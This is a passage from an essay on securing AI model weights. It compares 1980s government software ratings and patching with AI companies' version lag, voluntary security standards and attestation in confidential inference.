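In the NCSC's day, Honeywell could issue a fix for Multics, but each customer had to obtain and install it. An AI company that serves its own model controls both the software and the machines, so it can patch all its servers within days, and no buyer has to choose between an old rated version and a new unrated one. Doing this at scale is possible. When another participant on the mailing list doubted that large organizations could always run the latest kernel, Kroah-Hartman pointed to Android, which keeps billions of devices up to date with what he called one "very-overworked developer" guiding the work.

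The company also has few sites and knows them in detail, so a general product rating is less useful to it than something like the site official's approval, which it can revise whenever the software changes.

The C2 policy of 1987 required a rating, but an AI company that sells mostly to businesses and the public has no comparable obligation for its internal systems. The standards proposed in *AI Integrity* would be voluntary, and the SL5 Task Force aims to give companies the option of reaching SL5 within six months of choosing to do so. If nobody asks for a certificate, version lag does no harm, but no outsider has checked the protection either. The company develops, operates and evaluates the software itself, which is a sharper conflict of interest than the one RAMP's analysts faced.

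Demand for highly rated software to hold model weights might be stronger than it was for such systems in the 1980s, because an AI company would be protecting its own most valuable asset. But its research would slow and its processors would sit idle, while rivals that took less care would avoid both.

The same lag arises when a company's weights run on somebody else's computers. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* notes that running a model typically involves three parties, including the model's owner. The owner depends on software that another company installs and updates, much as a defense agency depended on Honeywell. Attestation helps, because the owner can check which version is running before releasing the keys. But it doesn't establish the software's quality, and every patch changes the identity that the owner has to approve. If the owner takes two weeks to examine a new version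 of vLLM, its list of approved versions will be two weeks behind the release.
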